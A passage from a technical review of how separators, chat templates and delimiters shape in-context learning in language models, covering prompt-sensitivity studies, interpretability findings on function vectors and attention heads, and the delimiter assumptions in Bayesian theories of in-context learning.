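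The best-scoring strings have no common theme. For Llama-2 7B on AGNews, "00:57", "Home Business New" and "The new text is the following:" all scored 92.2% on the 64 examples. A string that works best on one task can also do badly on a similar one. GPT-2 XL's best string for SST-2, a set of film reviews, was "cancell BlakesteamappsGr", which scored 85.9%. On MR, another set of film reviews, it scored 43.8%, while "Answer:" scored 82.8%. A string that signalled a verdict on a film well should have worked on both.

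A separator that wins such a search is therefore more likely to be offsetting the bias of one particular prompt, much as calibration does on purpose, than to have a hidden meaning. It may also make the model more likely to produce a valid label. With "Answer:", GPT-2 XL scored 7.2% on a task with six classes, well below the 16.7% expected from uniform guessing. Lu and colleagues didn't calibrate the probabilities, so their results can't show how much of the advantage would remain after calibration. A separator's ordinary meaning can still matter, as evidence about what kind of document the model is reading.

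Lu and colleagues also tried the method on GSM8K maths problems, using Mistral 7B with five demonstrations. "Let's think step by step" scored 38.3% and random strings averaged 37.8%, so the well-known phrase added almost nothing when the prompt contained worked examples. The best random string reached 47.3%, but this is weak evidence. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 questions per run, and with so few questions the highest of 160 scores can easily be 10 points above the average by luck.

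### Chat templates and the variety of answers

A concentrated output distribution makes a model repeat itself in tasks with many good answers, though it is harmless in classification if it favours the right label. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a random news item 1,024 times. With a bare instruction, the items covered topics including sports, health and politics, but inside the model's chat template they were overwhelmingly about science.

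Yun and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned open models with up to 8 billion parameters on nine tasks. For six of the tasks, such as explaining something or finishing a story, they generated ten responses to each of 512 prompts at temperature 1. A separate model turned each response into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and the diversity score was the average over pairs of responses to the same prompt of

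$$1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

This is zero when two responses have the same vector. For news, travel and book recommendations, GPT-4o extracted the topic, place or title from 1,024 responses, and they computed the entropy of the results. Their formula should keep this entropy between 0 and 1, but the reported values reach 4.8, so only comparisons within a task are safe.

The bare instruction gave more varied output than the chat template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The effect was clearest for stories. On one set of story openings, Llama-3-8B's score was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Yun and colleagues also found that the next-token distribution had lower entropy over the first 50 tokens with the template. Raising the temperature increased variety in both cases, but less with the template.

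One further format kept the layout of the chat template but replaced its special tokens with invented markers, and another used only the plain words "user:" and "assistant:". Both still gave clearly less variety than the bare instruction, though the plain words reduced it less than the markers did. The layout of a conversation therefore seems enough to narrow the output, even without the exact tokens from training.

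A bare instruction also differs from the format a chat model was fine-tuned on, so some of the extra variety could be worse output. To examine this, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same instructions with and without a chat template. The table shows diversity for explanations and stories, and accuracy on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

| Fine-tuning format | Prompt format | Explanations | Stories | GSM8K | IFEval |
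|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Chat template | 0.46 | 0.36 | 39.4% | 30.9% |
| Chat template | Bare instruction | 0.52 | 0.47 | 23.9% | 16.5% |
| Bare instruction | Bare instruction | 0.59 | 0.40 | 43.6% | 31.4% |

Accuracy fell sharply when the model fine-tuned with a template was prompted without it, but the model that never had a template was at least as accurate as the one that always did. The loss therefore comes from the mismatch between fine-tuning and prompt. The model trained without a template also gave the most varied explanations. Its stories, however, scored closer in diversity to those of the model that always had the template, which suggests that fine-tuning itself made the stories more alike, whatever the format. Yun and colleagues treat the model trained without a template as equal in diversity to the template-trained model with a bare prompt, but that isn't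 true of the stories.

### A bound on the change

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a formal account of why small changes to a prompt matter. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the vectors that the network has computed at a given layer for the last token of two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. If the vectors are close, a first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation) gives the change in the log-probability of a next token $y$:

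$$\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)^\top \Delta h$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ describes how fast the log-probability changes as the vector moves in each direction. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so, within this approximation,

$$\bigl|\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0)\bigr| \le \|\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

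As a hypothetical example, if the gradient has length 0.1 and the vectors are 5 apart, the log-probability changes by at most 0.5, so the probability changes by a factor of at most 1.65.

Liu and Chu computed the bound for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the vectors grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but too slowly to stop the bound from rising. Within a model family, models with a higher average bound also changed their answers more often between templates. Typing errors moved the vectors furthest in most cases, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases.

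They contrast this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly bring pictures of the same class closer together, and conclude that language models are sensitive because their layers push equivalent prompts apart. But the two sets of distances aren't comparable. They scaled every image vector to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2, whereas a distance of 70 between prompts is possible only without such scaling. Without it, vectors could also move apart because they get longer from layer to layer.

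In a more direct test, Liu and Chu replaced one prompt's vector with the other's at a chosen layer and let the network continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer differed between two templates by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the vector a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73. Liu and Chu take this as proof that the distance between the vectors causes the sensitivity. But copying one prompt's state into the other is bound to make the outputs more alike, especially near the end, where little computation remains.

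The bound does not predict which separator will favour which label. It is an upper limit, so the actual change can be small even when the bound is large. For example, if $\Delta h$ is at right angles to the gradient, the approximate change is zero however far apart the vectors are. The linear approximation also holds only for small steps, so the inequality can fail when the vectors are far apart. The bound covers only one token, so it does not determine whether the answer changes. If a new template halves the probabilities of both "positive" and "negative", both log-probabilities fall by 0.69 but the answer stays the same.

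Liu and Chu also report that the template explains more of the variation in the answer token's score than the question does, in all but two small GPT-2 models. The choice of templates probably contributes to this, because some of the 12 end with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token, while others end right after the last option.

Nor does the bound say whether a template shifts every query equally, which is what calibration assumes. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, provide evidence that it doesn't. They hid words of a multiple-choice question in every combination and recorded the log-odds $v$ of the correct answer each time. For two words $a$ and $b$, the interaction is what the pair adds beyond the two words separately:

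$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

A constant added to every $v$ cancels out of this formula, so calibration can't undo a change in the interactions. In one example, the model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. When Qin and colleagues changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template, its answer changed from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely moved (0.62 to 0.61), but the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even in examples where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

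Part of this instability may come from how interactions are calculated. An interaction among four words combines 16 values of $v$, so small unrelated changes in those values add up to a change about four times as large as each one. Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues find that interactions among many words are the least stable.

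## What do separator tokens do inside the network?

The trained models that researchers have examined store and collect information at separators. The last label separator matters most, because the model assembles its answer there. The separators inside the demonstrations also hold information about the task, although the labels next to them seem to hold more.

### How a colon can hold information about a review

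A transformer keeps one vector for each token, and every layer adds something to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. It consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel with different weights. The attention score $z_{ij}$ between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

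Here $W_K h_j$ is token $j$'s key, $W_Q h_i$ is token $i$'s query (unrelated to the query at the end of a few-shot prompt), and $d$ is the number of entries in each. So token $j$'s key affects how much later tokens attend to it, and its value, $W_V h_j$, is what they receive from it.

In format B of the film-review task, all the arrows start with nearly the same vector. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens. After a few layers, the vector at the first arrow can contain information about "a quiet, lovely film", but not about its label, which comes later. The vector at the newline after "positive" can contain information about both the review and its label, and the vector at the second arrow can contain information about the whole first demonstration. Later tokens can therefore get information about the preceding text by attending to a separator.

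### Labels need the formatting around them

*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave an early two-step account of where this information goes. In the early layers, it moves from the demonstrations to the labels, and in the later layers, it moves from the labels to the last token of the prompt. The experiments used GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J on four classification tasks.

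To test the first step, they stopped the labels from attending to the text before them. This changed the models' predictions considerably when done in the first five layers, but little when done in the last five. Blocking randomly chosen other words also made little difference. For the second step, they checked whether the last token's attention to each label predicted the model's answer. In the later layers it did so fairly well, scoring about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

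The labels don't hold everything the model needs from the demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues kept only the stored vectors of the labels, the model tended to output common words such as "the". They also had to keep the vectors of the formatting text, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The table shows average accuracy.

| What the model had in place of the demonstrations | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
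| Full demonstrations | 51.9 | 56.8 |
| Stored vectors of labels and formatting | 45.0 | 55.6 |
| Stored vectors of formatting and random other words | 40.0 | 31.5 |
| Labels and formatting as plain text, without the inputs | 38.8 | 40.8 |

The second and fourth rows use the same words, but the stored vectors come from a prompt that contained the inputs. The gap of 6 to 15 points therefore comes from information that the label and formatting vectors carry from those inputs. The third row shows that the formatting vectors can't replace the labels. But the second row keeps both, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the information is in each.

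### Hiding the template from the query

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested the formatting more directly. They sorted the tokens of each demonstration into template tokens (field names, colons and newlines), stopwords (words such as "the", along with commas and full stops) and content (the rest of the input). The model processed the demonstrations normally, and a mask then stopped the query from attending to some of these tokens. A masked token could still affect the query indirectly, through other tokens that had already attended to it. The query could always attend to the instruction and the labels.

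The table gives accuracy for Llama 7B with four demonstrations on AGNews, SST-2 and DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. The first row uses fewer test questions than the others.

| Demonstration tokens visible to the query, besides labels | AGNews | SST-2 | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.4 | 94.3 | 68.7 |
| Template only | 71.4 | 90.7 | 67.4 |
| Stopwords only | 58.0 | 84.6 | 43.9 |
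| Content only | 32.0 | 58.1 | 13.4 |
| All but template | 64.3 | 84.9 | 58.6 |
| All but stopwords | 79.5 | 94.2 | 69.0 |
| All but content | 77.0 | 91.9 | 67.4 |

Hiding the template lowered accuracy by 9 to 18 points, while hiding the content lowered it by only 1 to 5. Accuracy therefore depends least on the query's access to the words that describe the news story or the film, as long as other tokens have already encoded their information.

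In the paper's main results, hiding the template lowers accuracy by much more, 23 to 34 points on average, but these figures are probably wrong. For most datasets, the accuracy reported with the template hidden matches, to the decimal, the accuracy with only content visible, even though the query could also see the stopwords when the template was hidden. For OpenLlama 3B on SST-2, accuracy with the template hidden is 52.1% in the main results but 87.2% in a repetition with more test questions. On the newer Gemma 3 4B, accuracy averaged 81.4% with the template hidden and about 86% with either of the other two kinds of token hidden. So the template still matters most, but by much less than the main results suggest.

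Bai and colleagues also deleted the content words from the prompt instead of hiding them from the query. Accuracy was 6 to 18 points lower with the words deleted than with them hidden, and for Llama 7B it fell from 72.8% to 54.9%. The template tokens and stopwords are the same text in both cases, so this is the study's best evidence that they carry information from the content. Some of the loss could also come from how odd a demonstration looks when only its stopwords are left.

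Even punctuation can contribute to performance. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 7B scored 66.3% when the query could attend to only the template and the labels. Hiding the colons as well lowered this to 59.5%. For Llama 33B, hiding the colons lowered the score by only about 2 points, from 79.0% to 77.1%. The larger model also scored 71.8% when the query could attend to the template but not the labels, compared with 58.1% without any demonstrations. The labels therefore can't be the only tokens that hold useful information on this task.

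Bai and colleagues then changed the template itself, which few studies of the network's internals have done. The table shows average accuracy over six datasets.

| Field names | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Swapped, such as "Answer:" before the article | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| Random strings, the same in every demonstration | 49.3 | 68.2 |
| Random strings, different each time | 24.3 | 64.2 |

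Both the meaning of the field names and their repetition helped. Repetition probably helps the model recognise that the end of the prompt resembles the earlier places where a label followed. But these results are accuracies, so they don't show which step inside the network failed. Llama 7B scored only 11.4% on SST-2 with repeated random strings. SST-2 has two possible labels, so a score that low suggests the model often wrote something other than a label.

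### The vector at the last separator

The model computes its answer from the vector at the last label separator. Bai and colleagues report that Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2023) extracted vectors from the end of few-shot prompts and put them into prompts without demonstrations. The models then did the task about as well as if they had seen the demonstrations. Researchers call such a vector a task vector or a function vector.

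In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang and colleagues calculate the function vector of a prompt $p$ by adding up the outputs of selected attention heads at the final tab, $t$:

$$v(p) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} a(p, t)$$

They choose the set of heads $\mathcal{A}$ by testing which heads' outputs affect the answer. They inject the vector by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream of another prompt.

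Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, applied this method to a rule about arbitrary words. Each demonstration has three words separated by carets, and the third word repeats the first. Without demonstrations, Gemma 2 2B followed this rule in 1% of cases. Adding a function vector at the last caret, taken from prompts with ten demonstrations, raised this to 86%. A random vector of the same length didn't help. Wessel multiplied the function vector by 25 before adding it, so the experiment shows what the vector can do, but not that the model normally relies on a signal that strong.

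Accuracy fell from 86% to 13% when Wessel disabled nine heads that retrieve the word to repeat. So the function vector specifies which rule to follow but doesn't contain the answer, which other heads still have to find.

Wang and colleagues studied how several demonstrations combine into one function vector. They let the final tab attend only to demonstration $i$ and the query, which gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each demonstration. They then fitted the full vector as a weighted sum,

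$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

with the same weights for all prompts in a batch. For Gemma 2 2B, the cosine similarity between the sum and the real function vector averaged at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). Injecting the sum also recovered most of the effect of injecting the real vector.

However, the heads don't treat all demonstrations equally. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which most demonstrations fit two rules, such as a verb whose past tense looks like its present tense. In one test, three of ten demonstrations were unambiguous. When the demonstrations couldn't attend to each other, these three received 32% of the heads' attention to demonstrations, close to the 30% they would get from an equal split. When the demonstrations could attend to each other, the figure rose to 61%. The model therefore compares demonstrations before it combines them.

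These experiments treat a demonstration as a single block that includes its tab and newline. They show that the last tab collects information from the demonstrations, but not which tokens in each demonstration supply it.

### One storage site or several?

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) looked for a single position that stores the task. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five demonstrations of one task, such as repeating a word, and replaced some of the model's vectors with averages from prompts for a different task, such as writing a word in capitals. They then counted how often the model switched to the second task.

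Replacing the vector at the last token of the demonstrations or at the first token of the query never made it switch, at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the vectors of all the labels at layer 8 made it switch in 94% of 50 cases. Also replacing the vectors of the rest of the demonstrations raised this only to 96%, and replacing those of the inputs alone had no effect.

Switching worked unusually well for this pair of tasks. Across all 56 ordered pairs, mostly with ten test prompts each, the model switched in 16.7% of cases on average, and in at least half of cases for only seven pairs. A small change in the answer's format could also prevent a switch. Vectors from prompts that asked for a word in capitals had no effect on prompts that asked for a word in capitals followed by a full stop. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores a template for the output, spread across the labels, instead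 of an abstract description of the task.

Their result doesn't necessarily contradict the work on function vectors, where changing one position is enough. They didn't replace the vector at the final label separator, which is where the function vectors go. Their prompts also still contained intact demonstrations of the original task, while Wessel and Wang and colleagues injected vectors into prompts without any. And they counted only complete switches, so a replacement that made the second task somewhat more likely would still score zero.

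Gao and Gao traced the process in more detail in models that classify sentences as "foo" or "bar", using demonstrations of the form "sentence -> label". They made pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and copied activations (intermediate results in the network) from one to the other. In Qwen3-4B, their main model, about twenty heads add the class of each sentence to the vector of the label after it. The label's key then reflects the sentence's class, and its value reflects which label it is. At the last arrow, about ninety heads attend to labels whose key matches the class of the query and copy their values.

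To check the keys, they replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, which lowered the correct label's log-probability margin by 2.87. Copying only the changed keys at the labels, in nine of the model's 36 layers, lowered it by 2.35. To check the values, they swapped the two labels throughout the prompt. Copying only the new values at the labels in the same layers reproduced 86% of the swap's effect. The arrows and newlines therefore carry little of the mapping between sentences and labels.

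The arrow at the end of the prompt has a larger role than those in the demonstrations. Two heads add the query's class to this arrow's vector, and they account for 40% of the effect of replacing the query with one from the other class. In the other two main models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, more heads contribute to this effect. The last arrow also receives a signal that some label has appeared more than once. With this signal, the heads look up the labels. Without it, they mostly attend to the first token of the prompt, which carries no information about the label. This is one reason Qwen3-4B retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class and 96% with six.

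The earlier arrows receive a lot of output from attention heads, more than the words of the sentences do. One head at the last arrow puts 97% of its attention on the earlier arrows, but disabling it lowered the margin by less than 0.04. Disabling four other heads, two that attend to the arrows and two that attend to the query, lowered the margin by 0.12 or 0.25, depending on the label words. Gao and Gao suggest that the earlier arrows carry information about the prompt as a whole.

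In these results, the template seems to matter less than Bai and colleagues found, and the scoring may explain some of the difference. Gao and Gao compare only the probabilities of the two labels. If hiding a template token made the model less likely to write any label, the margin between the two might not change, but the accuracy that Bai and colleagues measure would fall. *Label Words are Anchors* found this kind of failure when the model had the labels' vectors without the formatting.

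The studies suggest that the labels store most of the link between inputs and answers, the template helps the model predict that a label should come next, and the model combines this information at the last label separator. None of the studies supports the idea that the whole task is stored in one place.

They disagree about what the last separator collects. Gao and Gao find that the heads select labels by how well the stored class matches the query, while Wang and colleagues find that they favour demonstrations that make the rule clear, largely regardless of the query. The difference may come from the tasks. A country's capital follows from one rule that applies to every query, and the answer can already be stored in the model, whereas the model can get the meaning of "foo" only from a demonstration of the right class.

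### The same task in a different format

Nearly all of these experiments keep one clean format throughout, whether it uses arrows, tabs or carets. Wessel also leaves out any word that the tokenizer would merge with the caret. The results therefore do more to explain how a model uses a format that works than why another format fails.

A few studies compare formats, though none compares separators. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) shows that function vectors depend strongly on how a question is asked. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different concepts in the same format were nearly identical (average cosine similarity 0.90), and they grouped by format instead of by concept. The paper also builds "concept vectors" from a different set of heads. These grouped by concept across formats, although some trace of the format remained (0.55). So a new format can greatly change the function vector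 while other heads still represent the same concept.

Other comparisons also find a mixture of shared and separate parts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that two styles of prompting, one of which uses examples, share on average 73% of the heads that represent the task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines a model that judges text either by rating it or by choosing a category. Only three of the 17 heads in the circuit had the same function for both kinds of answer in a grammar task, compared with ten of 25 in a sentence-similarity task.

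The same attention head can work differently in different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares two sentence templates that mention the same two people in a different order and require GPT-2 Small to supply the right name. One head copied the name in both templates but responded to different signals in each. On the same task, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that most heads in the known circuit barely changed their attention when the prompt changed. Looking only at where a head attends could therefore miss a change in how it works.

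To find out why a separator fails, researchers would have to compare the stored vectors under a good separator and a bad one. Su and colleagues did not make this comparison in their dictionary-lookup test.

Separators may affect the heads that, in Gao and Gao's account, add a sentence's class to its label's vector. These heads have to find the sentence that belongs to the label. If only a space separates the demonstrations, they might draw on the wrong sentence, and the later lookup would then return the wrong label even if the lookup itself worked perfectly. Nobody has tested this. Gao and Gao also built a small transformer by hand that reproduces the lookup, but its input includes each token's type, so it never has to detect where a sentence ends and a label begins.

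## What do the Bayesian theories assume about delimiters?

The Bayesian theories assume that a delimiter marks where each demonstration ends but gives little evidence about which task the prompt contains. Each demonstration is then a separate piece of evidence about the task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) builds the delimiter into its mathematics as a special token, and Wies and colleagues build it into theirs as a newline.

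In both papers, "delimiter" means the example separator. The label comes directly after the input, so an arrow or a cue such as "Sentiment:" has to count as part of the input.

### Inferring a hidden concept

In these theories, every pretraining document has a hidden concept that determines how its text tends to continue, such as "film reviews with verdicts" or "film reviews with genres". To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. It does the same with a few-shot prompt:

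$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \text{prompt}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a concept and $p(\theta)$ is its prior, the probability it has before the model processes the prompt. In-context learning works if the demonstrations make the right concept far more probable than the others.

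Suppose the verdict concept has a prior of 0.1 and the genre concept 0.9, and that each demonstration is four times as probable under the verdict concept. After three demonstrations, the odds for the verdict concept are $\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 4^3 = 7.1$, so its probability is 88%.

But the separators are part of the prompt too. If the separator after each demonstration is five times as probable under the genre concept, a demonstration and its separator together multiply the odds of the verdict concept by 4/5 instead of 4. After three demonstrations, the probability of the verdict concept is down to 5%, and further demonstrations lower it again. A proof that in-context learning works has to rule this out, so both papers make assumptions about the delimiter.

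### Documents from hidden Markov models

Xie and colleagues model documents with hidden Markov models, which move through a chain of hidden states and emit one token from each. The next state depends only on the current one. The concept is the table of transition probabilities between states. In short biographies, for example, the states might usually run from a name to a nationality to an occupation.

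A prompt comes from a different process. Each demonstration begins in a freshly drawn state, follows the transitions of the right concept $\theta^*$ for $k$ tokens, and ends with the label. A delimiter separates it from the next demonstration. The result is an unlikely document. After "Albert Einstein was German", a biography would normally give his occupation, but the prompt continues with "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". Xie and colleagues also list the choice of delimiter as a possible source of mismatch.

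The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the standard result about Bayesian inference with a lot of data, doesn't apply here. It typically requires observations that are independent or that come from the model itself, and under the pretraining distribution the demonstrations are neither. Xie and colleagues therefore prove their own theorem. They assume that the language model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly, so their theorem is about that distribution, not transformers in particular.

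### How the delimiter splits the prompt

The proof compares each wrong concept $\theta$ with the right one by the average log-ratio of their probabilities for a prompt $S_n$ with $n$ demonstrations and a query $x$:

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(S_n, x \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x \mid \theta^*)}$$

If $r_n(\theta)$ tends to a negative number, the ratio $e^{n r_n(\theta)}$ shrinks to zero and the wrong concept stops contributing to the prediction. To show that the limit is negative, Xie and colleagues need to break the probability of the whole prompt into one factor per demonstration.

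Assumption 1 makes the break possible. Certain hidden states always emit the delimiter, and no other state ever does. Whoever sees the delimiter therefore knows that the chain is in one of these delimiter states. Because the next state depends only on the current one, everything before the delimiter can affect the next demonstration $O_i$ only through that state $h$:

$$p(O_i \mid \text{earlier text}, \theta) = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{delimiter states}} p(O_i \mid h, \theta)\; p(h \mid \text{earlier text}, \theta)$$

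With a single delimiter state, the demonstrations would be exactly independent of each other given the concept. With several, the state can carry some information across the boundary, and the delimiter can also be more common under one concept than another. Assumption 2 limits both effects with four constants:

- $c_1$ is a lower limit on the probability of moving into any given delimiter state under the right concept.
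- $c_2$ is an upper limit on the same probability under every wrong concept.
- $c_3$ and $c_4$ are lower and upper limits on the probability that a document starts in a given delimiter state.

The proof then replaces the probability of the prompt with a product over demonstrations, at a fixed cost for each one. Theorem 1 requires the evidence in a demonstration to exceed that cost for every wrong concept:

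$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{KL}_j(\theta^* \| \theta) \;>\; \underbrace{\log\frac{1}{c_8}}_{\text{start error}} + \underbrace{2\log\frac{c_2}{c_1} + \log\frac{c_4}{c_3}}_{\text{delimiter error}}$$

The KL on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between two probability distributions. $\text{KL}_j$ measures how much evidence the $j$-th token of a demonstration gives, on average, for the true process over the wrong concept. The $c_8$ on the right is the smallest probability with which any hidden state can start a document under the right concept, and it appears because every demonstration starts afresh. If the condition holds, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations grows without limit.

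If $c_1 = 0.05$, $c_2 = 0.10$, $c_3 = 0.01$, $c_4 = 0.02$ and $c_8 = 0.01$, the delimiter error is $2\log 2 + \log 2 = 2.08$ and the start error is $\log 100 = 4.61$. Each demonstration must then provide more than about 6.7 nats of evidence. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.) An average demonstration therefore has to be about 800 times as probable under the true process as under any wrong concept. The first demonstration in format B has six tokens of content, so each token would have to provide about 1.1 nats on average.

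The next table changes only $c_1$ and $c_2$, to imitate different delimiters.

| Hypothetical delimiter | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Delimiter error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least twice as likely under the right concept | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.7 | 3.9 |
| No likelier under a wrong concept | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Up to twice as likely under a wrong concept | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Up to 100 times as likely under a wrong concept | 0.001 | 0.10 | 9.9 | 14.5 |

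The first row shows that a delimiter can help if it is typical of the right kind of document. In the last row, the delimiter more than doubles the evidence that a demonstration needs. Adding more demonstrations doesn't help to meet the condition, because each one brings another delimiter to offset. Longer demonstrations help because they add evidence without adding delimiters.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so in-context learning can still work when the condition fails. Xie and colleagues show that when it fails, under some further assumptions, the extra error is at most roughly proportional to the start and delimiter errors divided by $k - 1$. A concept that the demonstrations can't rule out must be similar to the right one, so it usually gives similar answers.

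The theorem also can't explain why real models perform differently with different separators. Any two delimiters that satisfy the condition lead to the same answers in the limit as the number of demonstrations grows, however different their constants are. An ordinary prompt has only a handful of demonstrations, which may be far from that limit, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Xie and colleagues don't estimate the constants for any real separator.

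Assumption 3 requires demonstrations to begin much like the text that normally follows a delimiter in pretraining. The total variation distance between the two distributions over starting states must be less than a quarter of the margin between the probabilities of the best and second-best answers. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of states. If the right label has a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, the distance must be less than 0.1.

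### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues built an artificial dataset called GINC to test whether networks trained on such documents learn in context. Its 1,000 documents come from five concepts and contain about 10 million tokens. The tokens are meaningless strings of letters, and the delimiter is a backslash. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, as a biography might pair "Einstein" with "nationality." The ten states with the first property emit the backslash, so Assumption 1 holds by design.

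They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, to predict the next token. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50, a 4-layer transformer scored 60.2%, a 12-layer one 81.2% and a 16-layer one 84.7%. The 12-layer and 16-layer models predicted ordinary documents equally well, so the theory, which is based only on the pretraining distribution, can't explain the gap in their accuracy. An LSTM with about as many parameters as the smallest transformer scored 95.8%, perhaps because LSTMs resemble hidden Markov models.

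In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared the same concept, when the transitions were random, and when the prompts came from concepts that weren't in the training data. The networks were therefore identifying concepts learned during training.

The order of the demonstrations mattered even in this simple setting. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four demonstrations and tried all 24 orders of each with the 4-layer transformer. Accuracy varied by 10% to 40% between orders of the same set. The limit in Theorem 1 doesn't depend on order, so the theorem doesn't cover this variation.

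The network's imperfect training and the documents themselves could both contribute to the order effect. In GINC documents, the entity stays the same from one token to the next with a probability of at least 0.9, including across a backslash. In the prompts, each demonstration starts with a random entity. Even a perfect model would therefore predict that the query has the same entity as the last demonstration, and which demonstration comes last depends on the order. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of imperfect training.

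The same feature makes GINC violate Assumption 3. After a backslash, a document keeps its entity with probability at least 0.9, while a new demonstration has that entity with probability 0.1. The two distributions differ by at least 0.8, and the assumption allows a difference of at most 0.25. Xie and colleagues write only that their prompts may not satisfy the assumption. In-context learning worked anyway, so the assumption is stricter than necessary.

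In some settings, especially when the transitions were highly predictable, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, and recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unnatural structure of the prompt is distracting at first. This fits the idea that demonstrations and delimiters can reduce accuracy, but GINC always uses the backslash, so the results don't show how the reduction depends on the delimiter.

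They also tested the prediction about length on GPT-3, with short LAMBADA passages as queries. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short demonstrations and 70.7% with five long ones. Repeating the five short ones to make the prompt longer gave 69.6%, while ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The differences go in the predicted direction but are small.

### A newline between independent strings

Wies and colleagues drop the hidden Markov models and allow any mixture of concepts, which they write as $\phi$. They also allow for imperfect pretraining, and give a number of demonstrations that is enough instead of a limit. In return, they need a stronger assumption about the delimiter. For any two strings $s_1$ and $s_2$ and any concept,

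$$c_1 \;\le\; \frac{P_\phi(s_1 \oplus \text{newline}) \cdot P_\phi(s_2)}{P_\phi(s_1 \oplus \text{newline} \oplus s_2)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{c_1}$$

where $\oplus$ joins strings together. (This $c_1$ and the $c_2$ and $c_3$ below are different from the constants of Xie and colleagues.) If $c_1 = 1$, whatever comes before a newline has no effect on what comes after it, once the concept is fixed. The prompt can still reveal the concept, so the model doesn't forget everything at each newline.

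Two further assumptions keep probabilities above zero. Every token must have a probability above $c_2$ after any text and under any concept, and every concept must have a prior of at least $c_3$. Without the first assumption, the newline that the user inserts after a label could have zero probability under the right concept, which would permanently rule that concept out.

The proof has four steps:

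1. Near-independence splits the probability of the prompt into a product over its $k$ demonstrations. The error is at most a factor of $1/c_1$ for each.
2. Each newline has a probability between $c_2$ and 1, so leaving it out changes the product by a factor of at most $1/c_2$ per demonstration.
3. The remaining log-ratio between a wrong concept $\phi$ and the right one $\phi^*$ is a sum of independent terms. On average, each equals minus the KL divergence between the two concepts.
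4. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives a bound that holds with high probability.

The result is Lemma 1:

$$\frac{P_\phi(\text{prompt})}{P_{\phi^*}(\text{prompt})} < \exp\left(-\frac{k}{2}\Bigl(\text{KL} - 8\log\frac{1}{c_1 c_2}\Bigr)\right)$$

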